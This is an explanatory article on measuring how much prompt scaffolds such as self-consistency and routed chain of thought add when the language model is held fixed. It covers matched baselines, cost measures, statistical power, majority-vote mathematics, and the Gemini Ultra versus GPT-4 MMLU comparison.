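# How much prompt scaffolds add when the language model is held fixed

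## What a scaffold changes and how to measure its gain

A language model takes in text and produces text. According to the glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. Ordinary software around the model turns it into a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent that works through a task in many steps. This surrounding procedure is called a prompt scaffold, and it determines what the model reads, how often it runs, which tools it can use and which output counts as the answer. Since 2022 researchers have published many scaffolds, such as self-consistency, ReAct and Reflexion, and have reported large gains in accuracy without retraining the model.

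A scaffold usually changes several things at once, so it is often unclear which of them produced the gain. For example, a method that has the model criticise and rewrite its answer also has it write several times as much text, and more text tends to raise accuracy whatever the text is for. To measure what the criticism contributed, an experimenter has to compare the method with the same model given the same resources but no criticism step.

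### The backbone and the scaffold

The *backbone* is the system's language model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed throughout the comparison. The *scaffold* is everything else in the system that determines the prompts, model calls, tools, memory and choice of final answer. The field uses these terms loosely. Hugging Face reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two as synonyms. The broad sense is better for measurement because a change in either layer can change a score. Even a chatbot has a scaffold, which puts the company's instructions before the user's first message and sends the earlier conversation back to the model with every new message.

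Scaffolds vary greatly in size. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes ReAct as a loop in which an agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe, a more complicated scaffold, runs an advisor before every action, then several parallel copies of the model that propose actions, then several more that rate the proposals. A single step therefore takes many model calls in Triframe but only one in ReAct.

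The baseline is a single chain of thought, which is one call in which the model writes out its working step by step and then gives an answer. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran small open models on grade-school arithmetic problems and counted about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chain. The *naive gain* of a scaffold is its score minus the baseline score of the same model.

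Three more terms describe what a scaffold may include. A *shot*, or exemplar, is a worked example placed in the prompt, so a 2-shot prompt contains two solved problems before the real one. The *sampling budget* is the number of outputs or tokens a method may generate for one task. *Oracle feedback* is information from the correct answer or the grading tests about whether the method has succeeded. It can greatly inflate a score. For example, a program that guesses A, B, C and D in turn on a four-option exam, and stops when the answer key confirms a guess, scores 100% with no knowledge of the subject.

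### What "frozen" has to cover

Holding a model fixed means keeping its reasoning settings constant as well as its weights. Papers often describe the backbone as frozen, meaning only that nobody retrained it. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium. Reasoning effort governs how much working a model produces before it answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that users complained about quality for six weeks, although the weights had not changed. Two other product changes overlapped with this one, so the effort setting does not explain all the complaints. For a later model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* announced a default of "xhigh" and an automatic switch for users who had never picked a level. Two runs at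 default settings, one before such a change and one after, use different reasoning budgets.

A setting does not always reach the model. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, ignored one of its own reasoning-effort fields for Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found a provider that never received the correct effort setting for the open model GPT-OSS, so all three effort levels scored the same there. Temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next token is, has a similar problem. Experimenters used to set it freely, but Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to OpenRouter.

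One model name can refer to several models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send queries flagged by the cybersecurity safeguards to Opus 4.8 and those flagged by the biology safeguards to Opus 5, while programmers configure the fallback themselves. A scaffold that rephrases a biology question could in principle trigger the safeguard when the plain prompt does not, so the experiment would compare two backbones. A frozen backbone therefore means one dated model version from one provider, with the same decoding settings, reasoning mode and fallback rules with and without the scaffold, and a log that confirms these conditions for each call.

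### What arrives together with the scaffold

When the language model is held fixed, replacing a plain call with a scaffold usually changes eight other things. Each can raise the score even if the scaffold's central idea contributes nothing.

| What changes | How it can raise the score by itself | What a matched baseline needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | Every call is another chance at the right answer | As many independent attempts, if calls are the budget |
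| Tokens | Longer working often raises accuracy | The scaffold's full token cost, including critiques, plans and discarded drafts |
| Shots | Worked examples teach the method and the answer format | The same examples |
| Tools | A search engine or calculator supplies what the model lacks | The same tools, in the simplest loop that can use them |
| Temperature | Some temperatures suit a benchmark better than others | The same temperature, or a separate run that measures its effect |
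| Feedback about errors | A failed test shows which answers to throw away | The same feedback, used only to trigger another attempt |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at the first success protects right answers from later damage | The same signal and the same right to stop |
| Prompt tuning | Trial and error fits the wording to the benchmark | Equal tuning effort on the same practice questions |

The *matched gain* is the scaffold's score minus the score of a simple baseline that has the same backbone, budget, shots, tools and feedback.

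The temperature row cannot always be satisfied, because repeated sampling needs randomness and many one-answer methods run at temperature 0. Mirzaei measured the effect of temperature by comparing one answer at 0 with one at 0.7 in six combinations of model and benchmark. The differences ranged from 1.5 points in favour of 0.7 to 5.7 points in favour of 0, which is as large as many gains that papers attribute to scaffolds.

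*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) provides a good example of a baseline matched for feedback. Several programming agents run the example tests that accompany a task, then debug or reflect when a test fails. Kapoor and colleagues gave a plain model the same tests and simply called it again after a failure, up to five times. Using these tests is fair if both the agent and the baseline can use them, because they are part of the task description. But a method that consults the hidden tests used for grading has oracle feedback.

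The *stopping rule*, the condition under which a method stops making attempts, can also disable a scaffold. Reflexion has the model assess its answer and retry if the verdict is negative. In Mirzaei's runs with the smallest model, the verdict was positive on every question, so the model never retried and the "Reflexion" score measured a single chain of thought plus a short self-check. Final accuracy alone doesn't reveal this, so papers on self-stopping methods should also report how often the method went beyond its first attempt.

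Prompt tuning is the least documented difference, because papers seldom include the discarded prompts. Kapoor and colleagues treat it as a fixed cost, paid once, as distinct from the variable cost of each run. If a scaffold's developers spent weeks tuning its prompts and the baseline uses a first draft, part of the scaffold's advantage comes from that extra tuning.

### Splitting the gain in two

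The standard opponent for a scaffold is the *equal-cost baseline*: repeated independent sampling with a simple selection rule, run at the cost the scaffold actually incurred. Where answers are numbers, the rule is usually a majority vote. With this baseline in hand the naive gain splits exactly:

**naive gain = (equal-cost baseline − single call) + (scaffold − equal-cost baseline)**

The first bracket is the gain from extra compute alone, and the second is what the scaffold adds beyond that. Suppose a single call scores 60%, a scaffold scores 74%, and majority voting with the same compute as the scaffold scores 70%. The naive gain is 14 points, of which 10 come from the extra compute and 4 from the scaffold.

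Those 4 points are still an upper estimate if anything besides budget differs. Suppose the scaffold's prompt included worked examples and the baseline's did not. In the same invented case, adding them to the baseline raises its score to 73%, and the matched gain is 1 point. The shares of the original gain credited to budget and to examples depend somewhat on which is matched first, because examples may help less once the budget is large. The matched gain does not depend on the order, which is a good reason to report it and treat the breakdown of the rest as approximate.

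The identity holds for any baseline, good or bad, because the baseline cancels out. But a weak baseline shrinks the first bracket and makes the scaffold look better than it should. Mirzaei's method for building a strong baseline takes little compute. It starts from 16 independent chains per question, draws random subsets of 1 to 16 chains, takes the majority answer in each subset, and records its accuracy and token count. This gives a curve of accuracy against token count. The scaffold is then compared with the point on that curve that matches its average token count.

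A fair comparison also needs the same selection rule for the scaffold and the baseline. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent samples passes the tests. For a task that the model solves half the time, pass@3 is 87.5%. A system that must submit one answer can reach that figure only if something identifies a correct sample, and in benchmarks the grader often does this. Comparing a scaffold that submits one answer with a baseline scored by pass@k therefore unfairly favours the baseline.

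Some studies compare scaffolds with each other instead of with a plain baseline. The *scaffold gap* is the difference between one model's best and worst scores across the scaffolds tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, Epoch AI put the effect of switching scaffolds at up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Such a gap shows that scaffolds affect the score, but not how much of the difference a larger budget or a better tool would explain.

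### Which cost to match

"Equal cost" has at least five meanings: equal calls, output tokens, total tokens, dollars or elapsed time. For short mathematics questions, it makes little difference whether we count output tokens or dollars, because the output is longer than the input. The choice matters more for agents, because the software sends the whole history back to the model at each step, so the model processes the early material repeatedly.

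*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 real sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 0.19 billion, a ratio of nearly 300 to 1. Providers keep recently processed text in a cache and charge much less for rereading it, but rereading still made up 59.5% of the estimated bill. New input made up 29.2% and output 11.2%.

An invented agent shows what this does to a comparison. It starts from a 10,000-token prompt and makes 20 calls. Each call writes 500 tokens, and a tool result adds 1,500 more to the history. Over the whole run the model reads 580,000 tokens and writes 10,000. A plain attempt at the same task reads the 10,000-token prompt once and writes 1,000 tokens. The prices are real ones, those of Claude Fable 5.2: per million tokens, $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for reading from the cache. (The sum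 leaves out any surcharge for writing to the cache.)

| Cost measure | The agent's cost | One plain attempt | Attempts the baseline can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Output tokens | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total tokens | 590,000 | 11,000 | 53 |
| Dollars, no cache | $5.04 | $0.12 | 42 |
| Dollars, with cache | $0.89 | $0.12, then $0.042 each | 19 |

The same agent may be compared with anywhere from 10 to 53 independent attempts. Matching elapsed time favors the independent attempts even more, because they can all run at once on enough machines, while the agent's 20 calls must run one after another. Whether the extra attempts help depends on how the final answer is selected. Majority voting improves quickly over the first few samples and then levels off, but the gains continue much longer when tests can identify a correct program.

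Counting only output tokens usually favors scaffolds, so a scaffold that loses on that count is unlikely to do better when input tokens are counted too. Mirzaei checked this for Best-of-N, in which the model writes eight answers and then reads them all to choose the best. Best-of-N used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain sampling, and counting input tokens widened its deficit in one setting from 14.1 points to 16.8.

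Kapoor and colleagues argue that dollars are the right measure for choosing a product but an awkward one for science, because prices fall. Fable 5.2 already costs a fifth less than its predecessor, with no change in what any scaffold does. Tokens and dollars can also move in opposite directions. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in an agent's tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover what was missing. For agents, it seems best to report input, cached input and output tokens separately, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

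A scaffold's cost is also an average over runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified problem, and the most expensive run on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. One run per task therefore gives an unreliable estimate of the budget that the baseline should receive.

### The benchmarks, and how small a gap they can show

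Six benchmarks recur in the literature on scaffolds:

- GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set, each with a single number as its answer.
- MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, 5,000 in the test set, from which many papers use a 500-problem subset known as MATH-500.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions in 164 tasks and checks them with unit tests.
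- HotpotQA poses questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- ALFWorld is a text-only simulation of a household in which an agent does chores, such as cleaning a mug and putting it on a shelf.
- GAIA sets questions for general-purpose assistants that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and that have one short, checkable answer.

A benchmark's size limits what it can show. It contains only a sample of the questions someone could ask, and another sample would give another score. The model's own randomness adds to this variation. Two runs of one model on one benchmark sometimes differ by more than the published scores of two rival models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for evaluations.

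The cheapest remedy is a paired comparison, in which scaffold and baseline answer the same questions and the analysis works on the difference question by question. Both sides tend to fail on the same hard questions, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the average difference:

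**SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )**

Here n is the number of questions, dᵢ is the scaffold's score on question i minus the baseline's (1, 0 or −1 if answers are marked only right or wrong), and d̄ is the average of these differences. In an invented example with 150 questions, the scaffold alone solves 12, the baseline alone solves 9, and they get the same result on the other 129. The scaffold therefore leads by 3 questions, or 2 percentage points. The standard error is 3.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from −4 to +8, so the data are compatible with either a helpful or a harmful scaffold. If both scores were near 70%, an unpaired calculation would give a standard error of 5.3 points.

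Real comparisons are similar. With 150 questions, Mirzaei's paired standard errors ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points, with a median of 2.6, so the typical comparison could detect differences no smaller than five or six points. With 100 questions, the standard errors would range from 1.6 to 3.9 points. A gap of two or three points would go undetected in nearly all of these comparisons, so a finding of "no significant difference" in such a study is weak evidence that the scaffold does nothing.

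Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 969 questions if the model's randomness has already been averaged away. With one random answer per question and the noise levels Miller uses in another example, the same formula gives nearly 3,900. GSM8K's full test set is big enough for the first design but not for the second, which would need a test set about the size of MATH's.

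Small benchmarks can recover some precision through repetition. For HumanEval's 164 tasks, Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that two models must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. Also averaging many runs of each task lowers the threshold to 2 to 4 points. The experimenter has to average the scores within each task before testing for significance, because repeated answers to the same task don't count as separate tasks. Lowering the temperature is a poor way to get steadier scores because it changes the behaviour under study and, in one of Miller's worked examples, triples the part of the variance that repetition cannot remove.

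Testing many scaffolds at once makes false alarms more likely. The usual threshold accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, so seven independent tests of useless methods produce at least one "discovery" 30% of the time. The Holm correction, which Mirzaei applies, counters this by ranking the p-values (the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no true difference) from smallest to largest. With seven tests, the smallest must fall below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. In Mirzaei's temperature check, the largest of six differences, 5.7 points, has a p-value of 0.031. This would pass as significant if reported alone, but with six tests it had to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083.

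## Self-consistency: many samples and a majority vote

Self-consistency, the equal-compute baseline, was originally a scaffold. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) asked a model the same question 40 times and kept the most common answer. With PaLM-540B, a Google model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, a naive gain of 17.9 points. The matched gain is zero by definition because self-consistency is its own baseline, so all 17.9 points count as a gain from extra compute. But other ways of using 40 calls gained far less, so it also matters how you use the compute.

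### The procedure and the original results

Self-consistency has four steps:

1. Write a prompt with worked examples. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues used eight handwritten examples, each with its reasoning and a last sentence of the form "The answer is 18."
2. Run the model on this prompt many times at a temperature above zero (0.5 or 0.7 in the paper), so that the chains of thought differ.
3. Read the final answer off each chain. A short program takes the number after "The answer is" and ignores the reasoning.
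4. Return the most common answer.

The comparison was with a single greedy chain, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. The greedy chain had the same worked examples, so the experiment matched shots but not budget. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs of 40 samples each. On GSM8K they found:

| Backbone | One greedy chain | Vote over 40 samples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
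| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 |

UL2, the weakest model, gained the least. It solved one question in 25, and a majority vote can only select answers that the model already gives fairly often.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 1 to 40. Accuracy rose with more samples but soon levelled off, and they suggested 5 or 10 as a practical starting point. With UL2 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, a single sampled chain scored 19.7%, below the 23.6% from greedy decoding. Voting over 5 samples gave 24.9%, over 10 samples 25.3%, and over 40 samples 26.9%. The first few votes therefore only made up for the accuracy lost to random sampling. These figures are noisy, with a standard deviation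 of about 2.5 points at the low sample counts.

Worked examples matter less when the answer is chosen by majority vote. Without any examples, PaLM-540B scored 43.0% on GSM8K with one chain and 69.2% with a vote over 40 chains. The eight examples raised the single-chain score by 13.5 points but the majority-vote score by only 5.2.

### The mathematics of the vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. With an odd number of samples n, the majority is right with probability

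**P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n**

Here k is the number of correct samples and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. With p = 0.6 and three samples, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the vote is right 64.8% of the time. The formula gives the first three rows below, and the last row averages two of them.

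| Chance that one sample is right | 1 sample | 3 samples | 9 samples | 41 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 98.0% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 60.0% | 64.8% | 73.3% | 90.3% |
| 0.4 | 40.0% | 35.2% | 26.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.8 on half the questions, 0.4 on the rest | 60.0% | 62.4% | 62.3% | 54.8% |

The curve flattens because an extra pair of votes can change the outcome only when the existing count is one vote apart. The change in accuracy from adding two votes is

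**P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, (n + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ᐟ² × (2p − 1)**

With p = 0.6, the first extra pair of samples adds 4.8 percentage points, the next 3.5, then 2.8 and 2.3. Going from 39 samples to 41 adds about 0.6. The last factor, 2p − 1, is negative when p is below one half, so every extra pair then makes the majority less likely to be correct.

As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Most mathematics questions have many possible wrong answers, so the correct answer can win with much less than half the votes. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, a large enough vote is almost always right. The right answer would almost always lose a large vote, however, if the model gave one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The number of samples needed depends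 on the gap in frequency between the two most common answers, and halving a small gap requires roughly four times as many samples.

A benchmark mixes questions of all these kinds. With more samples, the vote's accuracy soon reaches 100% on easy questions but falls towards zero on questions with a popular wrong answer. The last row of the table shows that average accuracy can rise at first and then fall, as it did in experiments by Chen and colleagues cited in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). The claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, that accuracy always improves with more samples does not hold for such a mixture.

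Some researchers describe the same limit as correlation between votes. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, uses the formula N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) for the effective number of votes, where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. With ρ = 0.3, eight samples are worth 2.6 independent ones. The samples for any single question are still independent draws, but their errors look correlated across a benchmark because the samples tend to get the same questions wrong.

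### What sampling supplies and what counting supplies

Self-consistency combines a source of varied answers with a rule for choosing among them. Wang and colleagues ran controls that separate the two.

Some of these controls kept the samples but changed the rule for choosing an answer. For PaLM-540B on GSM8K, the majority vote reached 74.4% accuracy. Scoring each answer by the average length-adjusted probability of the chains that led to it, which ignores how many chains there were, lowered accuracy to 22.1%. Adding up the same probabilities instead gave 74.1%, almost the same as the vote, because the chains all had similar probabilities. Another control, sample-and-rank, drew the same number of samples from GPT-3 and kept the most probable one. It beat greedy decoding but gained much less than the vote.

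Other controls kept the majority vote but changed how the answers were generated. Wang and colleagues reordered the worked examples in 40 ways, took one greedy answer from each prompt, and voted. PaLM-540B scored 59.6%, 3.1 points above a single greedy chain. Using 40 different sets of examples gave 58.9%. Both methods used as many calls as self-consistency and the same voting rule, so self-consistency's lead of about 15 points comes from random sampling. Beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once, was also a poor source of variety. On AQuA with UL2, a vote over ten beams scored 21.2%, against 25.3% for ten random samples.

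Later attempts to improve the sampling or the voting have had mixed results. Nitarach had GPT-OSS-120B attempt 50 olympiad-level problems eight times each, with different voters using different strategies, such as working backwards. With three mixtures of strategies, the model solved 40, 40 and 38 problems, compared with an average of 39.3 with the ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompt's score varied by 1.7 problems from run to run, so these results show no benefit.

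In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested seven ways of giving confident samples more weight in the vote, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote. Discarding samples can help more than reweighting them, but it can also lower accuracy. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept only the 10% of samples whose final portion had the highest confidence. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), this raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9%.

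A better method of choosing among the samples could score higher than majority voting. In Nitarach's competition, the organisers estimated that GPT-OSS-120B would solve about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 39.3 from voting over eight attempts. Some of that gap comes from the 12 additional attempts, and the rest comes from problems on which the model found the right answer but a wrong one got more votes.

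### When voting hurts

Voting often lowers the chance of a correct answer on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models 64 times on each question of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A 64-sample vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

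Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. A question that the model gets right 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one where the right answer leads with 40% can gain 60. Voting is therefore still worthwhile for a user who cares about average accuracy, but a modest average gain is a poor guide to what happens on a particular question. Bahuguna also tried to predict from a few samples which questions would benefit, but using the agreement among the samples or the model's token-level uncertainty did not improve accuracy meaningfully over voting on every question.

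Poor settings can make voting worse than a single call, even on easy questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared one greedy chain with a vote over three samples, using two 8-billion-parameter models and two benchmarks. The vote gained between 0.6 and 2 points in three of the four combinations, but accuracy fell from 90.7% to 74.7% for Ministral 3 8B on GSM8K. Some of the sampled chains contained garbled arithmetic or no readable answer, and Hu and colleagues suspect the sampling temperature of 0.7. They had also limited each sampled chain to 320 tokens, a third of the greedy chain's allowance, which may have cut some solutions short. Any scaffold would look good against a baseline this weak, so an experimenter should check that the vote beats a single call before using it as a reference.

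### Why it became the standard baseline

Self-consistency is a good baseline because it adds little to the model. It needs no extra training, tools, feedback or second prompt, and it draws each sample independently. Experimenters can also fit it to almost any compute budget by changing the number of samples. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes sampling and voting as the default way to combine a model's answers without supervision.

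Experimenters can also use a majority vote to test a single step of another scaffold. When a method has the model choose among its own samples, as in Mirzaei's Best-of-N runs, they can take a majority vote over the same samples and check whether the model's choice was any better.

The main restriction on majority voting is that answers must be easy to match. A program can count how many chains ended in 18, but two correct Python functions or two good essays rarely have the same text. For these tasks, the baseline needs another selection rule, such as running tests on each function.

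### The vote on models trained to reason at length

Models trained to reason write a long chain of thought before answering and often get a question right on the first call, which leaves fewer errors for a vote to fix. Three studies of models from 2025 measured how much voting still adds. Fu and colleagues voted over 512 samples on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) used up to 15 samples of Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) used five samples for each of 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test.

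| Backbone and benchmark | Samples | One call | Vote | Gain | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 512 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 14.0 | Fu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 512 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 8.4 | Fu and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 512 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 5.2 | Fu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 512 | 68.9% | 72.2% | 3.3 | Fu and colleagues |
| GPT-5, LSAT | 5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 1.7 | Ku |
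| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 15 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 1.6 | Loo |
| Claude Opus 4, LSAT | 5 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 0.9 | Ku |

Majority voting still adds a lot on difficult mathematics, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, where answers vary from sample to sample. On the LSAT, the larger models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of questions, so there was little disagreement for a vote to resolve.

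The small gains for models already scoring near the maximum are uncertain, because Ku's single-call score comes from only the first of the five samples. GPT-5 scored 98.8% in a separate single run, and using that score as the baseline would shrink its gain from 1.7 points to 0.2. Averaging all five samples would give a steadier single-call score. In Loo's experiment, another model picked the most consistent answer instead of strictly counting votes.

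Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning mode on and off to isolate the effect of reasoning. With reasoning on, wrong answers were more alike. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose from 38% to 51%. This should make voting less effective, because wrong answers that agree are more likely to win the vote. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average across the benchmarks and both model sizes.

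These two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500. Among the eight models Althoubi tested, an eight-sample vote added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. Each gain was a quarter of the improvement still possible for that group, so the reasoning models gained fewer points because they started with higher scores. On harder benchmarks, they gained a larger share of the possible improvement than the others.

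The improvement per token is much lower than these gains suggest. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, the first two extra samples added 1.2 points (0.6 per sample), and the next twelve added only 0.4 (0.03 per sample). The chains are also long. Fu and colleagues report that raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens. If that total covers all 30 questions, as seems likely, each extra chain averaged about 6,500 tokens, and each additional correct answer required about 24 million.

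*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports the accuracy of plain majority voting at fixed token budgets. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 50.8% with 250,000 tokens, 53.5% with 1 million and 56.9% with 5 million. Each extra million tokens added 3.6 points on average over the first increase and less than 1 over the second. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a harder set of science problems, the same twentyfold increase in budget raised accuracy only from 13.7% to 14.2%.

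Much of this computation is avoidable, because a few samples are enough to settle many questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared drawing a fixed 256 samples per question with stopping early, weighting votes by the model's certainty in both cases. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, early stopping scored 79.54% with less than a fifth of the compute, while the full 256 samples scored 79.71%. A scaffold that beats a fixed-size vote at equal compute may therefore still lose to a vote that stops when the answer is clear.

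## Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU: unequal shots and samples

In December 2023, Google reported that Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, had scored 90.04% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), compared this with the previous best, 86.4% by OpenAI's GPT-4. Ultra's score was based on 32 sampled chains of thought per question, while GPT-4's was based on a single answer after five worked examples. The 3.6-point lead therefore reflects differences in both the models and the scaffolds.

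### Both models under both procedures

The report's main table also gives each model's score under the other procedure:

| Backbone | Five shots, one answer | 32 chains of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% | 0.9 |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points when both models get five shots and answer once, but Ultra leads by almost the same margin when both use 32 chains of thought. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, so chance is very unlikely to explain either gap. The headline compared Ultra's higher score, from 32 chains, with GPT-4's lower score, from five shots and a single answer.

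A similar mismatch inflated the lead of Google's smaller model, Gemini Pro, over OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Gemini Pro scored 79.13% with eight chains, 9 points above GPT-3.5's 70% with five shots. When Gemini Pro also used five shots, it scored 71.8%, a lead of 1.8 points.

Even the four-way table compares runs that differ in several ways. The right column adds step-by-step reasoning, 31 more calls and a new rule for selecting the answer, and the table does not list a shot count for the 32-chain runs. The GPT-4 row may also compare two versions of the model, because OpenAI published the 86.4% in March 2023 and Google measured the 87.29% through OpenAI's API that November.

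### Voting only when the chains agree

The 32-chain score does not come from a plain majority vote. Google used a method that it calls uncertainty-routed chain of thought:

1. The model writes 32 chains of thought, and a program counts their final answers.
2. If the share of chains behind the most common answer exceeds a threshold, that answer is final.
3. Otherwise the program ignores the chains and returns the model's greedy answer, which the model gives without any written reasoning.

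Reasoning may lower accuracy on questions where the chains disagree. In *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-VL scored 67.1% on MMLU when it answered directly and 65.3% with one chain of reasoning. Voting over 5 chains raised the score to 68.3%, and voting over 40 raised it to 71.0%.

An appendix to the *Gemini* report separates the vote from the routing:

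| Backbone | Greedy answer | Plain vote over 32 chains | Routed vote over 32 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 84.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | about 87.3% | 87.3% |

The plain vote added 1 point to Ultra's score, and routing added another 5. GPT-4 gained about 3 points from the plain vote and nothing more from routing. The models are level with greedy answers, GPT-4 leads by 2.3 points with a plain vote, and Ultra leads only with routing.

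Agreement among Ultra's chains was a good guide to whether to trust the vote or the greedy answer. Routing always picks one of the two, and it scored 5 points higher than the vote and 6 points higher than the greedy answer. The greedy answer must therefore have been right and the vote wrong on at least 5% of the questions, and the reverse on at least 6%.

Google chose the threshold separately for each model on MMLU's validation split, which is kept apart from the test questions. A threshold of zero gives the plain vote, and one above 100% gives the greedy answer. Choosing the best threshold on the test questions would therefore guarantee a routed score at least as high as the better of those two methods, even if agreement among the chains carried no information. Choosing it on validation questions removes that guarantee, so a gain on the test set is evidence for the rule. Separate thresholds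 also gave GPT-4 the same tuning as Ultra, but Google designed the rule, and someone working on GPT-4 might have found one that suited it better.

### Microsoft's reply

*Steering at the Frontier*, published on December 12, 2023 by Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, applied Medprompt to GPT-4 on all of MMLU. Microsoft researchers had designed Medprompt as a scaffold for medical exams. It scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with twenty. An extended version, Medprompt+, reached 90.10%, 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra. That lead is about eight questions, so the two systems effectively tied.

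Like Google's routing, Medprompt+ combines reasoned and direct answers. According to *promptbase*, Microsoft's collection of prompting scripts, it adds ten direct few-shot prompts to the twenty reasoning calls. One more call asks GPT-4 whether the question needs a scratch pad. If GPT-4 answers yes, the reasoning calls get double weight, and if no, half. The 31 calls are close to Ultra's 32, but Medprompt also supplies worked examples chosen for each question, so the comparison still doesn't match shots. Microsoft's researchers added the direct prompts after noticing low scores on particular MMLU topics, which risks the overfitting that Google's validation split was meant to reduce.

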